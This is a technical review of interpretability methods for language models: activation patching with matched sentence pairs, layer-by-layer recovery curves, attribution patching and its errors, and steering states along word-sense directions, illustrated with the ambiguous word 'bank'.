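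| Replaced states | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| "Bank" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cue | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The last tenth of the gap comes from "was", which had already taken in information from "savings" in the first six layers. The recoveries from patching "bank" and the cue separately add up to 1.1, more than the 0.9 from patching both together, so the two partly supply the same information. Replacing the state at "bank" raises the score by 2.5 when the cue is "savings", but by only 1.5 when the cue's state comes from "river".

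Kadu and colleagues measure this kind of dependence with a contrast between four runs:

T = S(both) − S(cue) − S(bank) + S(none)

Here T is 2.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 2 = −1. If T were zero, "bank" would have the same effect whichever state the cue had. A negative T means the two effects overlap, and a positive T means they reinforce each other.

The calculation changes if the experimenter patches the cue at an earlier layer than the word. The new cue then changes the state at "bank" before the layer where the experimenter would patch it. To get S(cue), the experimenter has to hold "bank" at its base state at that layer while changing the cue.

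Patching one place at a time generally can't reveal such interactions, and Kadu and colleagues show why with a simple case. Let a number a summarise the first state and b the second, and suppose that b normally follows the line b = ma + c. Patching the first state moves both numbers along that line, while patching the second leaves a at its original value a₀. The product

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in either case. Two theories of the output that differ only by a multiple of this product therefore make the same predictions for every single patch, but they can disagree about what happens when both states change.

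In practice the interaction may be small. Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of attention heads that help GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. "Name Mover" heads copy a name to the output, and earlier "S-Inhibition" heads make them attend less to the repeated name. With the Name Mover's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. Results from a follow-up on 24 new prompts stayed within the researchers' preregistered size limits. The experiment did not test whether the earlier head changes what the Name Mover copies. A cue and an ambiguous word could easily interact more strongly, because the word's sense depends on the cue.

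### Noise or matched sentences

Matched pairs became the recommended method partly because of Zhang and Nanda's 2023 comparison of them with added noise. They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, and with noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. The peak effect of restoring MLP outputs was two to five times higher with noise than with matched subjects. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

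The cause may be visible in the name task, where noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. On normal sentences, the Name Mover heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. With matched replacements the pattern stayed the same, except that the names switched roles. With noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads closed the whole gap in the matched sentences (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it in the noisy ones (0.49). A savings sentence is ordinary text, so the unpatched runs avoid this disruption, although the patched run still combines states from two sentences.

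Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of score can change which position seems to matter. In the matched facts experiment, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total effect at its middle tokens when they measured probability, and 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

Measuring probability also missed one head that pushes the model away from the correct name, though measuring the logit difference revealed it. The average probability of that name in the altered sentences was only 3%, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. The same problem would arise with "flooded", which is already unlikely in the savings sentence.

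These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and only one direction, copying from the intact prompt into the altered one.

### How stable the results are

The effect of a patch can vary considerably between sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 Small on each input separately. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. If the effects of patching word states vary as much, the average over 25 independent pairs has a standard error of about 10% of the mean, and 100 pairs would reduce it to about 5%. Fast gradient-based approximations varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. These approximations are rarely necessary for an experiment on a single word, because each exact patch takes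 only one run.

Average patching effects can be stable even when individual results vary. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports patching experiments with 50 pairs and then with 100. The peak effect, measured as a difference in probability, changed by a median of 0.010. Of 119 statistical comparisons, 5 showed a difference at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance.

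The choice of score sometimes matters less than it did for Zhang and Nanda. In *Weight Patching* (2026), the same heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B stood out under both KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal vectors. This is weak evidence that scores are interchangeable, because the comparison covers one task and relies on visual inspection of heatmaps.

Changing the sentence frame may be more serious. Wu and colleagues searched for circuits on single sentences and found that the verb-agreement frames fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive. Circuits from paraphrased data had an average overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 when they resampled the original data. The two studies' results may differ because Méloux and colleagues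 averaged over whole datasets before selecting a circuit.

Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many samples drawn with replacement from the original data. For word senses, it is reasonable to draw whole words and frames instead of individual pairs. Fifty pairs built from "The … bank was" give a precise estimate for that frame but little evidence about "bat" or about "bank" in another sentence.

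## Choosing the position and the layer

The same patch can give a recovery of 0 at one layer and close to 1 at another, so a single score means little unless the experimenter knows what to expect at that position and layer. Part of this variation comes from the architecture, regardless of what the patched state represents.

A patch at "bank" can affect "was" only through attention in higher layers, so it cannot remove information that attention in lower layers has already copied from "bank" to "was".

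### The expected curve for an ambiguous word

In a hypothetical 12-layer model, only two attention heads carry the sense of "bank" between tokens. A head in layer 3 copies it from the cue to "bank", and a head in layer 8 copies it from "bank" to "was". An experimenter takes the state of "bank" from the river sentence and copies it into the savings sentence at each layer in turn.

Patching "bank" after layer 2 or earlier has no effect (recovery 0), because the two states there are still identical and the head in layer 3 then brings in "savings" as usual. Patching after any of layers 3 to 7 transfers the river sense completely (recovery 1). From layer 8 on, the patch again has no effect (recovery 0), because the head in layer 8 has already used the state that "bank" had after layer 7.

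A real model spreads both steps over many heads and layers, so recovery rises and falls gradually instead of forming this block. It is exactly 0 at the embedding, rises as information from the context reaches "bank", and falls once information about the sense has reached later words. The peak normally stays below 1 because this information can also reach "was" directly from the cue.

The two steps can also overlap. Suppose "was" starts drawing on "bank" in layer 5, while "bank" keeps taking in the cue until layer 7. If the experimenter patches after layer 4, "savings" partly overwrites the new state. A patch after layer 7 avoids that, but "was" has already absorbed some of the old state. Recovery could then be low for every single-layer patch, even though the model relies heavily on "bank". Overwriting "bank" at every layer within one run solves this, because "was" then gets the river version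 whenever it attends to "bank".

### The curve at the cue

The cue is a different word in each sentence, so copying its embedding has the same effect as replacing the word. If nothing else differs between the sentences, the cue's recovery curve starts at 1. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which patches prompts that define a word, likewise notes that early patches nearly replace the input where the tokens differ. High recovery at the cue in early layers therefore confirms only that the prediction depends on that word. The layer where recovery falls is more informative because it shows when the information has moved elsewhere.

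Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured such a curve in 22 open models. Each conversation contained a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", a prewritten answer, and a second question on the same topic. The two versions of each conversation differed only in one token, the "Yes" or "No" of the first answer, and the effect was the resulting shift in the log-odds of the second answer. As expected, restoring the "Yes" at the embedding reproduced 0.996 to 1.011 times the effect.

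Above the embedding, the share in the Qwen models stayed near 1 until 35–65% of the way up the network, then dropped steeply. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, it began to decline gradually at 15–30%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, about 0.18 of the effect still depended on the answer token in the final layers. A relative depth that works well in one model may therefore work poorly in another. Recovery above 1 is also not necessarily a bug. In one base model, the share reached 1.35 partway up, although the check at the embedding was exact.

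Armstrong chose the layers on half of the topics and reported results on the other half, so that a layer that scored best by chance could not inflate the results.

### Following a cue through a sentence

Sweeping over every position and layer can show where information goes after it leaves the cue. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) did this with ambiguous pronouns in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but changing the last word to "available" makes "he" refer to George. They masked the pronoun, had masked language models such as ALBERT fill the gap, and compared the probabilities of the two names. Then they swapped states between the two sentences at one token and one layer at a time.

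They wrote 200 sentence pairs, but even the largest ALBERT preferred the right name in both sentences for only 31.5% of the pairs. The main analysis used pairs that the model also got right in a grammatical version of the task. Judging by the reported statistics, there were apparently 58 of these.

Swapping the cue's state in early layers switched the prediction, and the effect began to fade around layer 9. By then, swaps at other positions also had significant effects, starting at layer 6 for the hidden pronoun, layer 7 for the remaining words, and layer 9 for the two names. In one example sentence, swapping the state at a comma mattered too. An experimenter would be unlikely to pick a comma in advance, which is a good reason to sweep all positions on a few pairs before settling on one.

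Two controls make the result more convincing. When the cues were synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", swapping had no significant effect anywhere. In the grammatical version, the cue was the verb form ("weren't" or "wasn't", with "They" in place of "Paul"), and the information took a more direct route. From about layer 7, the effect was larger at the pronoun than at any other position, and effects elsewhere were much weaker. So the best position to patch can depend on the type of cue, even in nearly identical sentences.

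Yamakoshi and colleagues also patched individual heads, and 23 of the 64 had a significant effect in at least one place. One carried information from the cue to other words in the sentence, and another, in the last layer, attended from the pronoun to one of the two names. Because they patched one place at a time, they could have missed heads that can substitute for each other. The layer numbers don't apply to models like GPT-2, because ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer and attends in both directions, so the cue could come after the pronoun.

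### Reading the prediction where the patch is

So far, the experimenter has patched one word and read the prediction at a later word. Patching and reading at the same position guarantees high recovery in the late layers.

The prediction at position i depends only on the final state there:

p(i) = f[h(i, L)]

where L is the last layer and f is the fixed conversion into probabilities. Copying the whole final state from the source makes the patched prediction equal to the source's prediction. S(patched) then equals S(source), so

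R = [S(source) − S(base)] / [S(source) − S(base)] = 1

This derivation doesn't depend on what the state represents, so it holds for "bank", for "the", and for two unrelated sentences. One layer lower, only the last layer's attention can bring in information from the base, so recovery is usually close to 1 there too.

Such a curve climbs to 1 and never has to fall. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* reports a token overlap of about 95% for late-layer swaps. This is probably an example, since a swap at an earlier word would lose its influence in the last layers. In experiments like this, the useful result is how early the curve rises.

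A cleverer way to use the last position is to choose prompts where copying the answer and copying something more abstract give different outputs. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave models a short text followed by a request. The source prompt might be a story with a question about its city, and the base prompt another story with a question about its main character. They copied the state at the last token from source to base at each layer. The patched model could then answer the base's question about the base's story, the source's question about the source's story, or the source's question about the base's story.

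In Pythia-2.8B, the patch made no difference before layer 13. At layers 15 and 16, it made the model name the city in the base's story, even though the base's question was about the character. The model did this as accurately as it answers ordinary questions. After layer 27, the model named the city in the source's story, which does not appear in the base. So the middle layers at the last position held the request in a form that later layers could apply to a new text, while the late patches overwrote the output. An experiment that scored only the source's answer would have missed the effect at layer 16 and found a large one at layer 28.

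Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. They tested 18 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 70B, on 15 datasets, and kept the 106 model-dataset combinations in which the model was already more than 70% accurate. In 98 of them, the patched model gave the answer to the transferred request at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. Request-patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state held more than the wording. In Pythia-2.8B, they also compared the patched run with a run on an ordinary prompt containing the base's story and the source's question. Attention patterns and the components' direct effects on the output differed by less than 12% between the two runs.

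The same idea works for word senses. For example, we can patch "bank" from the source "The river bank was" into the base "The savings bank is full of". If the sense transfers, words like "mud" should become more likely and "money" less likely. The model computed the patched state without seeing "is full of", so the state cannot already contain the prediction for what follows that phrase. It could still contain a loose association with rivers from the cue "river", so this test doesn't replace varying the cues.

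### Words that split into several tokens

If the target word spans several tokens, researchers usually patch the last one, because in a left-to-right model it is the word's only token whose state can depend on the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how and when Llama 2 7B assembles the word at that token.

One experiment artificially split words that normally have their own token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". Near the top of the network, it compared the model's state at the last piece of the split word with its state at the intact word. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. "Po" + "or" scored 0.91 against the intact "poor", so the model had largely recovered the word. "Err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against the intact "error".

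These two splits share their last token, just as "river bank" and "savings bank" do. In 6,409 such pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of single components at the last token from the successful split into the failed one and measured how much of the gap to the successful word this closed. The attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53%, more than any other component, and earlier patches had no effect.

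To check that this was specific to the word, they patched in the same component's output from an unrelated split word, such as "ta" + "ble", which closed only 8% of the gap. Without a patch, the failed split had the same top next-word prediction as the intact source word in 3.5% of cases. The matched patch raised this to 27.6%, and the unrelated one to 3.9%. For the successful split, the figure was 60.4%.

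Another control, using ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", is more relevant to cues. The same patch at "cat" closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. A cue like "river" is an ordinary neighbour of "bank", so it probably doesn't affect "bank" in one large early step.

Busigin and Pinter then reversed the design, using 6,254 pairs that share the first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". The attention output closed 1% of the gap, while the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53%. Attention seems to bring in the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

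Longer words take only a few more layers. When the researchers copied the whole state at the last token, they closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help pass the information along. Replacing all of their states with those from the failed run lowered the similarity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The last-token curves don't fall at later layers because the researchers measured similarity at the position they patched. Copying the state at the same layer where they measured similarity would automatically close the whole gap, so the finding is how early the curves rise.

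The required depth also depends on how a model represents word order. Across 12 models, those with rotary encoding, which gives attention the distance between tokens, reached 80% within one to five layers. Those that add a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. Copying the state after Layer 1 closed 60.5% of the gap in Llama 2 7B but only 2.3% in GPT-2 XL. Patching a split word that early in GPT-2 would mostly copy the last fragment.

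Sometimes the model fails to assemble the word at all. After "advance" + "d", Llama predicted "raft", as if the "d" had started the word "draft". It is worth checking that the model continues a split word sensibly before using it. It is unclear how far these results apply to naturally split words, because every word in the study had a single-token form to serve as the reference. Later words can also attend to the earlier pieces, so it is useful to patch all the pieces together as well as the last one alone.

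### The cost of a sweep

Each patch requires its own forward pass (one run of the model). Patching 100 sentence pairs like "The savings bank was" in both directions in GPT-2 Small takes 200 unpatched passes plus the number of patched passes given below. Those counts exclude patches at "The" because its states are the same in both sentences.

| What the experimenter patches | Patches per base sentence | Patched runs |
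|---|---|---|
| State at "bank", 12 layers | 12 | 2,400 |
| States at the cue, "bank" and "was" | 36 | 7,200 |
| Each of 12 heads per layer at those positions | 432 | 86,400 |
| Each of 3,072 neurons per layer at those positions | 110,592 | 22,118,400 |

At 1,000 short sentences per second, the first row takes a few seconds and the last about six hours. Larger models and longer texts quickly make the full sweep impossible. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

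### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an approximation. It treats the score as if it changed in a straight line as the state moves from its base value to its source value:

estimated effect = [h(source) − h(base)] · ∇S

The gradient ∇S gives, for each number in the state, how fast the score changes when that number changes. If a number differs by 2 between the sentences and its gradient is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the estimate. A single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for every position, layer, head and neuron. Covering all four rows of the table for the 100 pairs takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

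The estimate is inaccurate when the score doesn't change linearly. Attention weights are a common cause because they level off near 0 and 1. Suppose a head splits its attention between two words, and the patch raises one word's logit advantage over the other from −6 to 2. That word's attention weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88. The slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, far below the actual change of about 0.88.

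Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this type in Pythia-12B. To correct them, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only from there on, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also describe misses caused by cancellation. For example, if a component adds 2 to the score directly and subtracts 1.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5. If the estimate puts the indirect part at −2, the estimated total is zero. Repeating the backward pass once per layer, with that layer's contribution removed, exposes many of these cases.

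Attribution patching is less reliable for whole states, the main target in word-sense experiments. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared its estimates with real patches on 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to choose between two names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were useless. Their alternative, which treats attention weights and some other parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, reached 0.956 with the same amount of compute. It also gave considerably better estimates for whole states.

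One possible cause of the inaccurate estimates was layer normalization, which rescales each state before attention and the MLP use it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this with versions of GPT-2 that work without layer normalization. The estimates for whole states did not become more accurate, so layer normalization cannot be the only cause.

For heads and neurons, the errors are smaller but still considerable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured them in 14 combinations of model and task, for the five components with the largest true effects. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, was 15–22% on the name task and 42–69% on factual recall. The tasks aren't fully comparable, because the name task used natural swaps, while in the factual prompts a random token replaced a word. Matched sense pairs are closer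 to the natural swaps, which is mildly encouraging.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch. They correct for it by adding a second-order term:

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the difference between the two states and H describes how the slopes themselves change. On the name task in GPT-2, this lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when they split the patch into five smaller steps. But in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and even five steps brought it down only to 18%.

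Exact patches can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a small GPT-2 example. On a single prompt, they patched a sample of components, took the median error, and shifted the remaining estimates by that amount. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the largest estimates. Learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts cut the error in estimated average effects on factual completion by 75–79%, but the extra computation is worthwhile only over a few thousand prompts.

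With 100 sentence pairs, it is simpler to patch the word's states directly and use gradients only to rank heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues recommend then patching those heads and neurons in ranked order to remove false positives. To look for components the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and check whether the output changes.

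## Moving a state along a sense direction

Patching the state of "bank" from one sentence into another copies every difference between the two states, including traces of "river" as well as the word's sense. An experimenter can instead average the states of "bank" over many river sentences and, separately, over many financial ones, then shift a state only along the vector between the two averages. This vector is a sense direction, and researchers call such shifts steering.

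### Adding, removing and setting

Let μ(river) and μ(financial) be the average states at "bank" after one layer, each taken over sentences with that sense. The sense direction is the difference of means:

v = μ(river) − μ(financial)

If the sentences come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. Dividing v by its length gives a vector of length 1, u = v / ‖v‖. The dot product h · u is then the coordinate of a state h along the direction, and there are three ways to change it:

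- Adding the direction: h′ = h + αv
- Removing it by projection: h′ = h − (h · u)u
- Setting the coordinate to a chosen value t: h′ = h + (t − h · u)u

Adding moves every state along the direction by the same amount, which the strength α controls. Setting gives all states the same coordinate along the direction, so states that start further from this value move further.

Suppose a state has only two numbers. Two river sentences give (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two financial sentences give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). The river average has the coordinate 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along u, and the financial average has 1.4. A new sentence about savings has the state (2, 1) and the coordinate 2.

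| Edit | New state | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add v once | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Remove by projection | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Set to the river average | (4.64, 4.52) | 6.4 |
| Set to the midpoint | (3.14, 2.52) | 3.9 |

These edits change the state only along u. The coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is −1 in every row. Copying the whole river state (3, 5) would have changed that coordinate to 0.6.

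Removing the direction (third row) sets the coordinate to 0, which is beyond the financial average of 1.4. This pushes the state further from the river sense instead of making it neutral between the two. Setting the coordinate to the midpoint, 3.9, is a better way to erase the difference between the senses.

The rest of the procedure is the same as for a patch.

### One direction for many sentences

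A patch can succeed because of something peculiar to one pair of sentences. If a direction learned from some sentences also works on others with new cues, the model must separate the two senses similarly in both sets. At a minimum, the experimenter should compare the direction's effect with that of a random vector of the same length.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may store the sense in a form that varies between sentences, or in a subspace of several directions.

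Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, ran a large test of this kind between words rather than senses. To build a direction from "treasury" to "bank", they asked the model to guess a word from lists of clues. "Money, finance, teller, account" pointed to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" pointed to "treasury". They averaged the differences between the final-token states over about 130 such pairs of lists, then added this average while the model completed ordinary sentences. Within each model, they used the same layer and strength for all 15 word pairs.

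GPT-4o rated how far each completion moved toward the target word, from 0 (no improvement) to 2 (a clear shift), with 1 meaning a partial shift. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 1.28 for openings that already called for the target word, 0.66 for openings that called for the other word, and 0.18 for unrelated ones. The second result matters most because it is the only case where the direction has to replace one word with another, and its average is less than a partial shift.

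A direction built from the two words' embeddings, rescaled to the same length, scored only 0.43 on the first group. What the layers compute from context therefore seems to matter more than token identity. However, Wang and colleagues chose target words with one dominant sense, so their results don't show whether a single direction separates the two senses of "bank".

### Choosing the strength

A strength that works in one model may not work in another. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed the tense and aspect of verbs by adding multiples of unit vectors. Llama-3.1-8B needed multiples of 5 to 25, while Qwen-2.5-7B needed 100 to 250. Klerings and colleagues attribute this difference to Qwen's states generally being longer. In both models, states also get longer with depth, and the best multiple tends to increase too.

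One remedy is to express the shift as a share of the typical state's length, as Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, do:

h′ = h + pρu

where ρ is the average length of the states at that layer and p is a percentage. Their direction points from clear sentences toward ambiguous ones, not from one sense to another, and they tried values of p from 0.1% to 200%. If the states have an average length of 60, a 10% shift adds a vector of length 6. In a layer where the average length is 300, the same vector would be a shift of only 2%.

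Comparing the shift with the distance between the two sense averages is also useful. If the averages are 3 apart in the layer where states have length 60, the 10% shift moves "bank" by 6, twice the distance between the averages. Both figures are worth reporting, since a shift that is small relative to the state's length can still be large relative to the distance between the senses.

### Strength and position

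The usable strength also depends on how many positions the experimenter edits, and which ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, steered two chat models toward 100 concepts, such as "HTML/CSS attributes". They multiplied the difference of means by increasing factors and recorded the approximate factor at which most outputs became corrupted.

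| Edited positions | Limit in Gemma 2B | Limit in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Both models tolerated a shift 10 or 16 times as strong at only the last prompt token as at every prompt token. The number of edited positions can't fully explain this difference, because editing up to 32 output tokens had the same limit as editing one prompt token. The concept appeared most often at moderate strengths, below these limits, and less often as corruption spread.

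For an experiment on "bank", the first row is the closest match because it also involves a single position. But "bank" comes before the scored position, so its limit may differ, and the experimenter has to find it with a separate sweep. A factor taken from a study that edits every token could easily be too weak for one word, which might lead the experimenter to conclude wrongly that the direction has no effect.

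Even at a suitable strength, whether a direction works can depend on where it is added. In one example, Klerings and colleagues had Llama repeat "It is snowing" while they added a past-tense direction. Adding it at all the verb's tokens in the prompt gave "It was snowing", but adding it only at the last of them changed nothing. During generation, adding it worked at the token just before the verb but not at the verb itself. They examined only a few sentences this way, but the example is another reason to try editing all the tokens of a split word.

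The rest of the sentence can also counteract the shift. Klerings and colleagues obtained the intended tense in 94% of cases with Llama and 96% with Qwen when the model could write any sentence. When the model had to repeat or convert a given sentence, the best result for tense was 73%, and results for aspect fell as low as 18%. The word "savings" probably counteracts a river direction applied at "bank" in a similar way.

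A word with three or more senses, such as "current", may need a separate direction for each sense. An intervention can then add the new sense alone or also subtract the old one. For tense and aspect, subtracting the full vector of the old category lowered success by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Removing the old category by projection mostly avoided this loss, but was not clearly better than adding the new direction alone.

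### Predicting when a direction will fail

A direction can have the intended effect on average and still shift many sentences the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built directions for 36 behaviours and personality traits of Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun made each direction from 250 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions and tested it on 500 other questions. About a third of the answers shifted away from the intended behaviour, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

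Two measurements on the training states predicted which directions would be reliable. One is how well the individual differences agree with their average:

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

where dᵢ is the difference between the two states in pair i. Suppose one pair differs by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), because the second numbers cancel, and its cosine with each pair's difference is only 0.6. Such cancellation also makes v short. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as v, and for the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If all the differences within a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would mean agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

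The other predictor is how well the two groups of states separate along the direction:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √[(s₁² + s₂²) / 2]

where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average coordinates and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. In the two-number example the averages are 5 apart. If the standard deviation in each group were 1, d′ would be 5 and the groups would barely overlap. If it were 5, d′ would be 1, and one fixed shift would leave many states on the wrong side.

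The experimenter can compute both measures before changing anything. The evidence for them consists of correlations across 36 datasets in one model, and none of the datasets concerned word senses.

Braun also measured how many pairs are needed for a stable direction. For most behaviours, a direction from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and about 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. More steerable behaviours needed fewer pairs. RAW-C has two sentences per sense and CoarseWSD-20 has 46 training sentences for the river sense of "bank". Both fall far short of these numbers, so a direction for "bank" will usually need extra sentences.

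More than one direction may work. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that the resulting directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The directions from all seven worked about equally well when averaged over all behaviours. If the same is true of word senses, a successful direction is one of several that shift the prediction, and it would be a mistake to call it the model's axis for "bank".

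The effect on a single sentence is harder to predict. For pairs of test prompts, Gao and colleagues compared the shifts each prompt would need to express a concept. They found almost no relation between the similarity of these shifts and the similarity of the strengths at which the concept appeared (a correlation of −0.034).

Their explanation is that the difference between two states mixes many overlapping concepts. A shared direction therefore has one part along the shift that a given sentence needs and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on the mix of concepts in that sentence. This mix can't be recovered from the difference between the states, because if a model has more concepts than dimensions, several mixes add up to the same vector.

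In one experiment that fits this account, they shrank the part at right angles. The outputs stayed coherent at higher strengths, but the concept also took more strength to appear. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence, since noisy measurements of when a concept appears could also produce it. Whatever the cause, any report of results should include the share of sentences that move the wrong way alongside the average effect.

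### Moving a graded variable to a target value

Adding a direction pushes a state toward a sense, but related senses, such as those of "lamb", may call for intermediate values. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) developed a method for such values in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, using verb bias as their variable. English allows both "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favor one form over the other. They measured the bias of 22 verbs as a model's average preference for the form with "to", on a scale from 0 to 1.

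They first showed the model several sentences with the same verb and form, and stored the state at the verb in the last sentence. They averaged such states to make steering vectors. Adding one of these vectors at the verb of a new sentence made the model favour the form of the earlier sentences, at least from the middle layers on.

They then changed the verb bias within these vectors. They reduced each vector to its 50 main directions of variation and fitted a regression that predicts the bias. In its simplest form the prediction is y = β₀ + β · z, where z is the reduced vector, and the smallest change that moves it to a target y* is

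Δz = (y* − y)β / ‖β‖²

This is the same operation as setting a coordinate, but in the units of the variable. In the two-number example, a scale with 0 at the financial average and 1 at the river average is y = −0.28 + 0.12x₁ + 0.16x₂. The state (2, 1) has the value 0.12 on this scale. Moving it to 0.5 requires adding (0.38 / 0.04) × (0.12, 0.16) = (1.14, 1.52), which gives the midpoint in the table. For verb bias, Zhou and colleagues used a version of the regression that keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

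With unedited vectors, verbs biased toward the form with "to" pushed the model further toward that form. Replacing each bias b with 1 − b reversed the relation. Setting all the biases to 0, or all to 1, nearly eliminated the differences between verbs. These results are for Llama-2-13B, and Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller Llama models. They edited only the vectors they added at the verb, so the experiment tests what information those vectors contain but does not show how the model uses bias in the states it computes itself.

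Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that a successful edit can mislead. They edited a measure of how unexpected a form was for its verb, and the model's preferences changed as predicted from layer 15 on. But unexpected forms have a stronger effect when the model reads the sentences themselves, and the unedited vectors did not reproduce this difference. The model could respond to this variable after an edit, even though the variable had not driven the original effect.

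If adding a sense direction raises the probability of "flooded", the later layers can respond to that direction, but here too they may do so through pathways that stay inactive on ordinary text. Removing the difference between senses from natural states tests more directly whether the model's usual predictions depend on it.

### Sense vectors added to a model

A different approach is to build a model with explicit sense vectors and then change their strength. Backpack language models, introduced in 2023, have several vectors for each token and make every prediction from a weighted sum of these vectors. The drawback is that they need this structure from the start of training.

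Cruz and Aji tried to convert SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary model with 360 million parameters, into a Backpack. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357. They suspect that a few vectors cannot hold everything the model uses. The 32 main directions of its final states covered 84.9% of their variance, and 287 directions were needed to cover 95%.

Their own method, ACROS, leaves the original model unchanged and adds a second pathway beside it:

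H = B + gM, with M = Σₖ Σⱼ C(k, j) E(k, j)

B is the original final state at the position where the model makes its prediction. E(k, j) is the k-th of 32 sense vectors for the token at position j, and C(k, j) is its context-dependent weight. The gate g is a single number that starts at 0, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Cruz and Aji trained only the added parts, on 10.5 billion tokens, and perplexity stayed at 25.09.

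The sense vectors depend only on the token's embedding, so "bank" has the same 32 vectors in every sentence, and the context changes only their weights. The vectors don't correspond to dictionary senses. For "article", one vector lies near "published", another near "news" and "press", and a third near "ruling" and "judiciary".

To intervene, Cruz and Aji multiplied the contribution of one sense vector of the target word by b = 1.2, which changes the final state by

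Δh = g(b − 1) C(k, j) E(k, j)

They converted this change into logits and added it to the model's output. No layer runs after the edit, so its effect doesn't propagate through the network as the effect of a patch at "bank" would. The experiment can show that a sense vector points toward suitable output words, but not that the original model's layers use such a direction.

On the 5,161 CoInCo cases, scored by the combined log-probability of the human substitutes, the result depended on how the vector was chosen.

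| Choice of sense vector | Cases where the score rose | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the human substitutes | 100% | +0.00164 |
| Based on the model's own top predictions | 89.8% | +0.00111 |
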